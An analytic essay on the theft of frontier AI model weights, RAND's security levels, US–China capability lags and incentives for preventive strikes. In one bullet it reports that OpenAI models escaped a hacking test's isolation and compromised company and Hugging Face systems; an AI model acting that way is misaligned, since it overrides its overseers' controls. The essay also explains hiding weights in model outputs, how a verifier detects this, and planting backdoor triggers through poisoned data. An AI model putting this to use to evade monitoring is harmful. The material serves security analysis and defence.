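# Stealable AI Model Weights and the Incentive to Strike First

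## What model weights are and why rival states want them

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. A much shorter program combines these numbers to turn a question into an answer, given enough specialised chips to do the arithmetic. Developers spend a great deal of money finding the right numbers and then store them in files, which anyone who gains access can copy. Foreign intelligence services therefore have a reason to steal weights. They may also have a reason to disable the data centers where developers produce and run them. The risk of theft and the risk of attack affect each other, but researchers disagree about whether one increases or reduces the other.

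### Weights, training and running a model

A language model converts text to numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers with its weights through many layers, and gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer's computers feed the model a passage, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction. They adjust all the weights accordingly and repeat the process with more passages, covering trillions of fragments in total. Later rounds also adjust the weights, but they reward the model for working code or correct answers instead of accurate predictions.

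Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. Chips load the weights into memory and use them to process new text. This does not require the original developer's involvement.

That independence is easiest to see when a developer gives its weights away. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes closed-weight models, which outsiders can reach only through a developer-controlled interface, from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, an open model by the Chinese company Z.ai, from a public website and loaded them onto its own cloud servers. CAISI staff then checked the copy by reproducing scores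 that Z.ai had reported on a science and a mathematics benchmark. After that, they needed nothing from Z.ai. A stolen closed model would work in much the same way, as long as the thief also had, or could reconstruct, the software needed to run it. The thief could also get around the developer's safeguards, as CAISI notes anyone hosting an open-weight model can.

The files are large but manageable. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on its Kimi blog, describes its leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as "3T-class", meaning it has about three trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, that comes to roughly three terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

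Almost all of a model's cost lies in finding its weights, and copying them costs almost nothing. A government that steals the plans for a fighter aircraft must still build the factory, master the alloys and train the workers. Stealing weights is much closer to stealing the finished aircraft, except that the owner keeps an identical copy.

A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. Moonshot ran short of them in July 2026. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A state with a stolen model could likewise have the weights but too few chips to run them for everyone who wanted to use them.

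### Theft, sabotage and open attack

Writers on the AI race often put theft, sabotage and military attack together as "interference". They do quite different things to the two sides.

Stealing model weights means copying them out of the system meant to hold them, which security engineers call exfiltration. The owner keeps its own copy and can go on running, selling and improving the model, but it loses exclusive access and may not find out for months, if ever. The difficulty of the theft depends on the developer's defences, which the research organisation RAND grades from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states.

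Sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or wrecking a data center's cooling, delays a rival but doesn't directly give the attacker a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes sabotage ranging from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage to the machines. It argues that sabotage is easy enough to form the basis of a deterrence system, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

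An open attack, such as a missile strike on a data center, also leaves the attacker without a model. But it is an act of war, and the victim's government will probably know whom to blame. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the analyst Karl Mueller stresses that a large physical strike would be unmistakable, whereas the source of a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or even an assassination might stay hidden. A threat to retaliate works poorly against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

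The same intrusion can serve both theft and sabotage. An intruder with access to a developer's network could copy files one month and corrupt them the next, and a developer who found the intruder could not easily tell which was planned.

Motives for attacking also differ, and an old distinction from the study of war matters a good deal for AI. A preemptive attack is one a state makes because it thinks the other side is about to attack. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked, but the case counts as preemptive because Israel expected it to.

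A state launches a preventive attack when it expects a rival to be much stronger in a few years and would rather fight now than then, even if it does not expect the rival to attack soon. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the early nuclear age, neither of which went beyond talk and planning. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

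Governments facing a rival's lead in AI have mainly preventive reasons to attack, because they fear what the rival's data centers will let it do later rather than an imminent attack. Preemptive reasons can still arise. If each government suspects that the other is about to strike its data centers, each has a reason to strike first, whatever it thinks about the long run.

### How far apart the United States and China are

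The main powers in this contest are the United States and China. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The most recent measurement puts the lag at 93 days, which is a smaller figure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. That model was Claude Fable 5.1, made by the American company Anthropic. By December Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the same scale, compared with 337 for Kimi. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights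 on November 4, and it grew by one day every day after that. It will drop when the next strong Chinese model comes out, so the three-month figure applies only to early December.

Other tests give longer lags, particularly in hacking, which is probably the skill a defence ministry would ask about first. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level overall with an OpenAI model from the previous December. In April, it had found another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind. These evaluators used different tests on different models, so some spread is expected. Together, their results suggest a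 lag of three to eight months during 2026, probably shrinking.

America's AI lead over China has not vanished, although some people thought so in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in one evaluator's front-end coding tests and unsettled policymakers in Washington who had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. On Raschka's broader measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, a much smaller gap than Washington had assumed.

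These comparisons cover only released models. Raschka notes that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a Chinese developer could be holding back a model too. This is a serious limitation because a spy service would presumably care most about the models that nobody outside the company has seen.

The United States leads China by far more in computing power than in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Stealing model weights could close the gap in models overnight, but it would not reduce the gap in chips.

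The United States is currently the leader and China the laggard. Most of the reasoning about theft and attack would still apply if their positions were reversed. A Chinese breakthrough would give American officials the worries that Chinese officials may have now.

### Why a lead might become permanent

Some researchers and former officials think that in AI, unlike in most industries, even a three-month lead could provoke a war, because AI systems can do AI research. If such systems came to do it without human direction, each generation would speed up the development of the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues call intelligence recursion. Suppose the leader reaches this point three months before the laggard, and its research then runs ten times faster than today (a figure chosen only for illustration). In those three months it would make 30 months' worth of progress at today's pace. The laggard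 may then accelerate too, but the leader would already have better systems, and its lead could keep growing. The end point would be superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which its owner could use to speed up every kind of military research at once. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Eric Schmidt, the former chair of a US government commission on AI and national security, imagine sensors that find every nuclear submarine and missile defences that stop any retaliation. A state with such tools would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist it. It could then make its lead permanent by forbidding those rivals to catch up.

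Every step of this argument is open to dispute. On the first, there is some sign that progress is speeding up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the earlier trend predicted, at a time when AI contributes to AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. The step from better AI to military supremacy looks weaker. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect AI to surpass humans soon, yet they list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the challenges an American national project would have to overcome. The political scientist James Fearon goes further, arguing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that no AI could give its owner a reliable disarming strike against a nuclear power that had prepared for one. He reasons that the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and keep its systems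 off any network, while the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike.

Fearon's case seems stronger, at least for the next few years, because a first strike that works nine times out of ten is still a catastrophe for whoever orders it. But governments act on what they believe, and Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could motivate a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were technically unrealistic. A formal theory of first strikes has to start from that fear, whether or not it is well founded.

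### Whether stealable weights provoke attack or prevent it

Suppose two rival governments both think a lead in AI might be worth a great deal, and both know that weights can be stolen. One argument is that this makes an attack more likely. The leader could lose its advantage in an afternoon without knowing it, so it has a reason to use that advantage while it lasts, or to attack the computers its rival would use to run a stolen copy. The laggard can anticipate this and may strike first.

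The opposite argument is that stealable weights make a preventive attack less likely. States launch such attacks because they fear falling behind for good, and a state that expects to steal its rival's model within weeks does not have that fear. It has no need to bomb a data center whose contents it can copy, and bombing would destroy what it hopes to steal. The leader would also have less reason to gamble on a bid for dominance that its rival could soon match. Weak security also lets each side see how far the other has progressed. Barnett and Scher observe that mutual deterrence by sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to watch each other's projects and interfere with them. If this argument is right, a government that succeeds in securing its weights may make its data centers more tempting targets.

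## How weights can be stolen and how well they are guarded

Both arguments depend on how easily a state could copy a frontier model. Most discussion of that question starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study that draws on interviews with 32 people, mostly senior staff at AI companies and security specialists from government and industry. It lists ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, and describes what a company would have to do to stop each class of attacker.

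### Routes in, and who can use them

RAND counts 38 ways to steal weights and sorts them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over employees' accounts, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. A fifth is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original model's outputs, and exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are closer to traditional espionage: reaching or eavesdropping on networks with no internet connection, entering a building, tampering with a supplier's products, and bribing, extorting or planting employees.

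Very few of the attack routes RAND lists are speculative. RAND included a route if it found a real attack of that type, if most of the experts who commented thought such attacks likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public. A company also cannot make up for weakness against one category of attack by spending more on another, since even excellent network security does nothing about an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed.

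RAND then divides attackers into five classes of rising ability:

- amateurs
- professional hackers who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts
- criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees
- leading state agencies on their standard operations, which the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year
- the most capable states on the handful of operations they care about most

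Experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. Eight routes got the lowest possible score for every class except states. A company that prepared only for criminals would therefore have no reason to guard against them, and a state could use them.

The interviewees mostly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed about what states can do, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers who matter most in a contest between great powers. RAND suspects the estimates are too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

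### The five security levels

Each security level matches one class of attacker. A company at a given level also needs everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates, the built-in protections of a large cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weight storage only on servers, guarded data centers, logs of sensitive access, testing by outside specialists |
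| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central weight stores, interfaces that resist copying, approval of sensitive changes by at least two people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on most standard operations | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states on most top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

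A company can reach SL2 by thoroughly applying well-understood security measures. SL3 is harder because the company has to protect itself from its own staff. RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights, and would stop even authorised researchers from reading the file directly.

The largest jump is from SL3 to SL4, where RAND calls for hardware instead of software to enforce the most important rules. In confidential computing, for example, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine still can't read them. Interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it was not ready for use at full scale in 2024.

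RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Why the size of the file helps the defender

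A model's owner can slow theft over the network by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Normal use can continue under such a limit, because each answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes of text and includes none of the weights. The weights themselves are far larger than a list of passwords, which an intruder can copy in a moment, so a thief would need much longer to copy them.

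The time needed to copy a stolen model out over a network is the file size divided by the connection speed. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 12 days at one megabyte per second, or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take three times as long. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model sixteenfold with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. A thief who could do the same to a frontier model would cut the 116 days to about a week.

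Much lower limits are possible on machines that only researchers use. In one arrangement that RAND suggests for SL3, researchers can run any code on the weights, but the server sends out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to steal. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part of the file is at least ten times smaller than the whole, partly because models still work fairly well when each weight is stored less precisely. A file one-tenth the size would still take about 28 years to steal.

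Servers that answer the public cannot work under such a limit. A busy service may send out hundreds of gigabytes of answers a day. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use the whole stream could take a terabyte of weights in one day. RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different machines, because a research cluster needs to send out far less data than a public service.

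Limits on network traffic also don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. The size of the file gives the defender time only if guards, searches and locked-down machines already block faster ways of removing it.

### Catching weights hidden in a model's answers

The stream of answers to customers is the hardest route to block. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in its replies. An accomplice posing as a customer could then collect them. Filters that search for strings of digits or odd phrasing won't catch this, because the replies can read normally.

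Their defence relies on how language models pick words. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and a separate step then picks one using a random-looking number. The computer calculates that number from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can calculate the same number.

Suppose the model gives "river" a probability of 50%, "stream" 30% and "brook" 20%. One common method divides the line from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so that "river" covers the stretch up to 0.5, "stream" the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, and "brook" the rest. If the random number generated from the seed is 0.62, the next word has to be "stream". A thief who wants to encode stolen data in the text, with "river" for a zero and "brook" for a one, must override that choice. A separate, trusted server that has the seed can repeat the calculation and detect the wrong word.

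But even an honest server doesn't repeat its work perfectly. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the boundary between "river" and "stream" may fall at 0.499 on one run and 0.501 on the next, and a number very close to 0.5 could produce either word. Rinberg and colleagues measured this variation and used it to estimate how likely an honest server would be to produce each word. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide information only in the near-ties, which are rare. Checking a reply also takes less computing than writing it, because the second server can process the finished text all at once instead of word by word.

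The method was tested on openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. For the largest, it cut the information a thief could smuggle out undetected to less than 0.5% of the traffic, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Two hundred days is about as long as China's current lag, so a country that far behind might build an equally good model itself before the stolen one arrived. The delay would be much shorter if the thief compressed the weights.

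The false-alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as under 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their introduction, a difference of up to a hundredfold that would matter a great deal to a service with millions of customers. The method also covers only one of the routes by which weights could leave, and it works only if the attacker has not taken over the checking server too. Rinberg and colleagues present it as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and as groundwork for SL5.

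### What SL5 would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March on behalf of a non-profit task force, describes SL5 in more detail. Security chiefs and engineers from several AI companies contributed, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, and a budget of up to $1 billion. The main intended customer is a company close to automating its own AI research, when a rival state would badly want either to obtain the model or to stop the company from using it.

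The draft calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can access the weights. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights out would take too long to be useful even if every other defence failed and nobody noticed. Staff carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

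The rooms meet the US government's rules for its most sensitive intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals and double sets of interlocking doors. They contain no wireless devices, and nobody may be inside alone. The company vets and monitors its employees according to how close they get to the weights. The chips encrypt everything they send to one another and prove their identity before they receive data.

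Companies cannot buy all of this yet. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor that an attacker might control, and that chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their security promises. Better chips take years to design, which is one reason the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. It hopes that by then a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

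The draft leaves several problems unsolved. A private company may not be able to vet staff well enough without the government's help. Nobody knows how to reliably screen incoming training data for hidden attacks. If encryption between distant sites cannot withstand attack by a state, companies may have to stop training one model across several data centers, or find a way to do it by shipping drives between them. A model inside a sealed network could not serve the public, so only the company could use it. This level of protection would be a heavy burden on developers, whether or not it is strategically wise.

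### How well the leading companies protect their weights now

Outside assessors place OpenAI and Anthropic around SL3. The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews had put both companies at or just below that level, according to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, thinks neither fully reaches SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates frontier companies as roughly equivalent to SL3.

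Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the precise rating, but Anthropic does not claim to be much better protected. Faisal reports that the company's August 2026 risk report places two groups outside the scope of its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. The risk report adds that no frontier developer can yet protect against these groups. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring does not yet cover every employee or all activity on its sensitive computing clusters.

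According to the same commentary, Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 was a large advance in offensive hacking, so it restricted the model to invited users. It then released Fable 5 to the public with the same weights and broader filters to block dangerous requests. This makes the gap more serious, because anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that the ratings are not too harsh:

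- A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this included about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights.
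- Researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).
- OpenAI's own models escaped a hacking test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how they got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

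An intruder inside a company's network would still have to complete several more steps to steal a terabyte of weights, and none of these incidents shows that a thief could do so. But the incidents involved a few contractors and a small firm, which have far fewer resources than an intelligence service.

### Whether a state has already stolen frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no government or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The closest official accusation came in September, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that Chinese AI companies were systematically extracting the abilities of American models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the method was distillation, which needs only a model's outputs, not its weights.

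Weights have leaked without any known help from a state. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The first was a language model from Meta in 2023, and the second was one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the files seem to have come from someone with legitimate access.

The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and frontier models have been worth a major intelligence operation for only a few years. A company that discovered a theft might well keep it secret, and so might its government if it wanted to watch the thief. A cautious official in either capital should probably plan for the possibility that some weights have already been stolen, without assuming that they have.

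### Whether any defence can keep a determined state out

Some people in the field think that efforts to protect model weights are largely futile. Brundage is sympathetic to their argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* but rejects it. They argue that an attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose among many routes. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance files from the US government, and the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though Iran had protected it heavily. That operation, Stuxnet, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

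The doomers also think that security hampers research too much. A company whose competitors are only a few months behind cannot stay ahead if its research slows by half, and requiring government clearances would exclude the many foreign researchers on whom American developers depend. They see little point in protection strong enough to stop a state if it also destroys the lead it was supposed to protect.

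Brundage replies that this is true of protecting everything, but not of protecting weights alone. He expects most algorithmic secrets to leak, because an employee can remember a research idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are harder to leak because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Hardly anyone needs direct access to them, even among researchers, because almost all work with a model involves only sending it inputs and reading its outputs. A company can therefore let people use the model while keeping the weights file locked away.

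He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet commerce. Some of these keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners use them constantly and routinely keep them safe. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a key is tiny and can stay inside one sealed device, whereas a frontier model's weights are spread across many chips that must exchange data at great speed. RAND recommends developing similar sealed devices for AI, but Thiergart and colleagues find shortcomings in current chips, so much of that work remains.

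Brundage also aims for less than perfect security. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one, so that a rational state wouldn't bother. This becomes harder as models become more valuable. Once a training run costs several billion dollars, a state could spend more on theft than Stuxnet reportedly cost and still save money. A state that lacks the chips to train such a model might pay almost anything to steal one, because it couldn't build one instead.

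I think each side is right about a different period. Very strong protection for weights in particular seems technically possible, and Brundage's argument from size is hard to answer. But the hardware isn't ready, the companies are near SL3, and even the people working hardest on SL5 don't expect to have it before 2028. Until then, a state that makes a particular model its top priority should expect a reasonable chance of stealing it.

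### Whether AI helps the thief or the guard

AI systems that find software flaws are useful to both attackers and defenders. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that more than 100 signatories of an open letter similarly warned that time to prepare is limited.

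The reasoning is that developers get the strongest models first, so they can find and fix flaws in their own code before anyone else has a tool as good. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos 5 when it kept the model from general release and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. Open models lag half a year behind in hacking, which gives some idea of how long such a head start lasts.

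Attackers have also gained from AI, even without the best models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious operations between December 2025 and August 2026 and finds that attackers with AI work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. All of them used Anthropic's less restricted models, and the company found no such activity on Fable or Mythos. The Hacktron break-in fits this pattern, since a small team did what once took a larger one.

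Weaker attackers probably gain the most from AI. Leading intelligence services already had a stockpile of undisclosed flaws and specialists to find more, so AI mainly saves them time. A criminal group or a moderately capable state may now be able to carry out operations that only a leading agency could have in 2024. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a company that hasn't changed its defenses since 2024 may now meet only a lower level.

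AI may also weaken the encryption that many defences rely on. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on December 2, 2026, that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to move to newer forms of encryption as soon as possible. The draft SL5 standard requires encryption on every link between sites, so developers would have to adopt the newer encryption before they could rely on those links.

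AI will probably help thieves more than defenders for the next two or three years, but defenders should benefit more in the long run, at least in protecting weights. An AI can thoroughly check an enclave that runs a small amount of signed software, and finding another software flaw does not get a terabyte through a hardware limit on data transfer any faster. But those protections take years to build, and an attacker can already use a flaw-finding model against the large, constantly changing systems that developers run today.

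## What a state gains from stolen weights

A state that copies a frontier model's weights gets the product of a training run that may have cost the owner hundreds of millions of dollars. The copy's value depends on whether the state has the chips to run the model and the engineers to adapt it, and on how soon the owner builds something better.

### Chips to run the copy

Most states could run a few copies of a stolen model. A leading AI chip has about 200 gigabytes of memory, so three terabytes of weights fit on 15 chips, or perhaps 20 with room for the text the model is processing. Two or three servers would be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons designers.

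A government that wants the model to serve its whole economy, or to do the work of 100,000 researchers, needs far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing power for AI, even counting the chips China makes itself. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. If both countries ran the same model equally efficiently on all their chips, the United States could run seven to nine copies for every copy China ran.

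The gap in computing power may be growing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, but executives at Chinese AI companies also complain of the shortage.

Beijing seems willing to accept some of that shortage. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. But by then China had bought none of the chips that the US had newly allowed it to buy. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks the Chinese government wanted to protect its own chip industry.

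### Engineers to adapt it

Finding engineers is a smaller obstacle, at least for China. The weights reveal the model's basic design, and open models come with public software that a thief could modify to run the stolen model. The hardest job would probably be getting a model built for American chips to run well on Chinese ones. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief can also use further training to remove the model's safeguards.

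A state may find it hard to trust a stolen copy. Banerjee suggests that an owner could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, and so recognise a stolen copy if the thief offered it to the public. The same method could make the copy misbehave. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger like this, and thinks Chinese officials are well aware that a foreign developer could do it. A defence ministry would hesitate to build a command system on a model that might contain such a trigger. Using the model to find software flaws would be less risky, because the ministry's staff can check whether each flaw is real.

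### How long the copy stays useful

Suppose a thief is six months behind and copies the owner's best model on the day the owner finishes it. The owner releases a better model every three months, and the thief's own developers keep working at the same pace. The table shows how many months of progress separate each model from the stolen one.

| Months after the theft | Owner's best model | Thief's best without the copy | Thief's best with the copy | Thief's lag with the copy |
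|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | None |
| 3 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 3 months |
| 6 | +6 | 0 | 0 | 6 months |

The thief has parity for three months. After six months, its own developers have built a model as good as the stolen one, and its lag is the same as it was before the theft.

If both sides advance at the same speed, a stolen model stays ahead of the thief's own models for as long as the thief was behind on the day of the theft. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Raschka's measure puts it at 93 days, in which case China would match a stolen model in about three months. Any time spent smuggling out the file shortens the advantage, so a two-month transfer would use up most of a three-month lead.

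A thief that could copy every new model soon after its developer finished it would never fall far behind. But a developer that discovered a theft would tighten its security. Banerjee notes that the thief might therefore get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many.

### If the copy can do AI research

Stealing a model that can do AI research could speed up the thief's later progress as well as help it catch up. The next table starts from the same six-month lag and shows where each side stands half a year after the theft, in months of progress at today's pace.

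| Research speed after the theft | Owner's best model | Thief's best model | Thief's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Thief's speed doubles, owner's stays the same | +6 | +6 | None |
| Both double | +12 | +6 | 6 |
| Thief's doubles, owner's triples | +18 | +6 | 12 |

Because the owner still has the model too, the thief catches up only if the model speeds up its work more than the owner's. This could happen if the owner deliberately held back, for instance because it no longer trusted its own systems. Parrack calls this pacing and thinks the United States can do it without losing its real advantage over China, which is in chips rather than a few months of research.

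An automated researcher is a running copy of the model, and its ideas need testing, so a country with more chips can run more researchers and more experiments at once. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster, and thinks that stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader. But a thief with fewer chips than the owner would get less than a fivefold gain, though nobody knows how much less. A state with one-ninth of the owner's chips would get one-ninth as many useful results if results rose in direct proportion to chips, but a third as many if they rose with the square root of chips because extra researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work.

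National chip totals probably exaggerate the American advantage. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep competing with one another. If the leading American company held a quarter of the country's chips, a nine-to-one national advantage would give that company a lead of just over two to one against a fully pooled Chinese project.

A thief gains more from this kind of model than from an ordinary one, even if it still falls further behind. In the last row of the table, its lag grows from six months to 12, but would have grown to 18 without the theft. The benefit lasts after the thief's own developers reach the level of the stolen model, because the thief started accelerating earlier.

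### Why know-how may be worth more than weights

A thief with only the weights has a finished model but not the method for making the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, examines how developers could protect that method. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, whether in training, later refinement or use.

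They write that weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while know-how gives a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to every model it later builds. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that stole this technique before its inventors published it would have gained no new model to run, but it could have made each of its later models much more useful.

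Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state eight months behind in technique could double the effective computing power of its chips by stealing the techniques it lacks.

Stolen know-how still could not make up for a large shortage of chips. A state with one-ninth of the owner's chips would need algorithms about 25 months ahead of the owner's to catch up, and it cannot steal what the owner has not discovered. Know-how is therefore most valuable to a state that has chips, data and engineers but lags in technique, while weights are most valuable to a state that could not have done the training run itself.

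Know-how is also much harder to contain, as Brundage expects. An important idea may be in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of dozens of employees. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent a leak like that.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal know-how. Most also work against weights, but six are new, including reading a researcher's screen and coaxing details out of someone in conversation. The experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, such as exploiting exposed passwords or former employees. Stopping the most capable states would require researchers to work only at approved sites, accept limits on travel and perhaps live on the premises. A company would have to change how it recruits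 and works to do that.

Stolen know-how can go out of date too. Some techniques stay valuable for years, while others lose their value within weeks because a rival finds them independently or a better technique replaces them.

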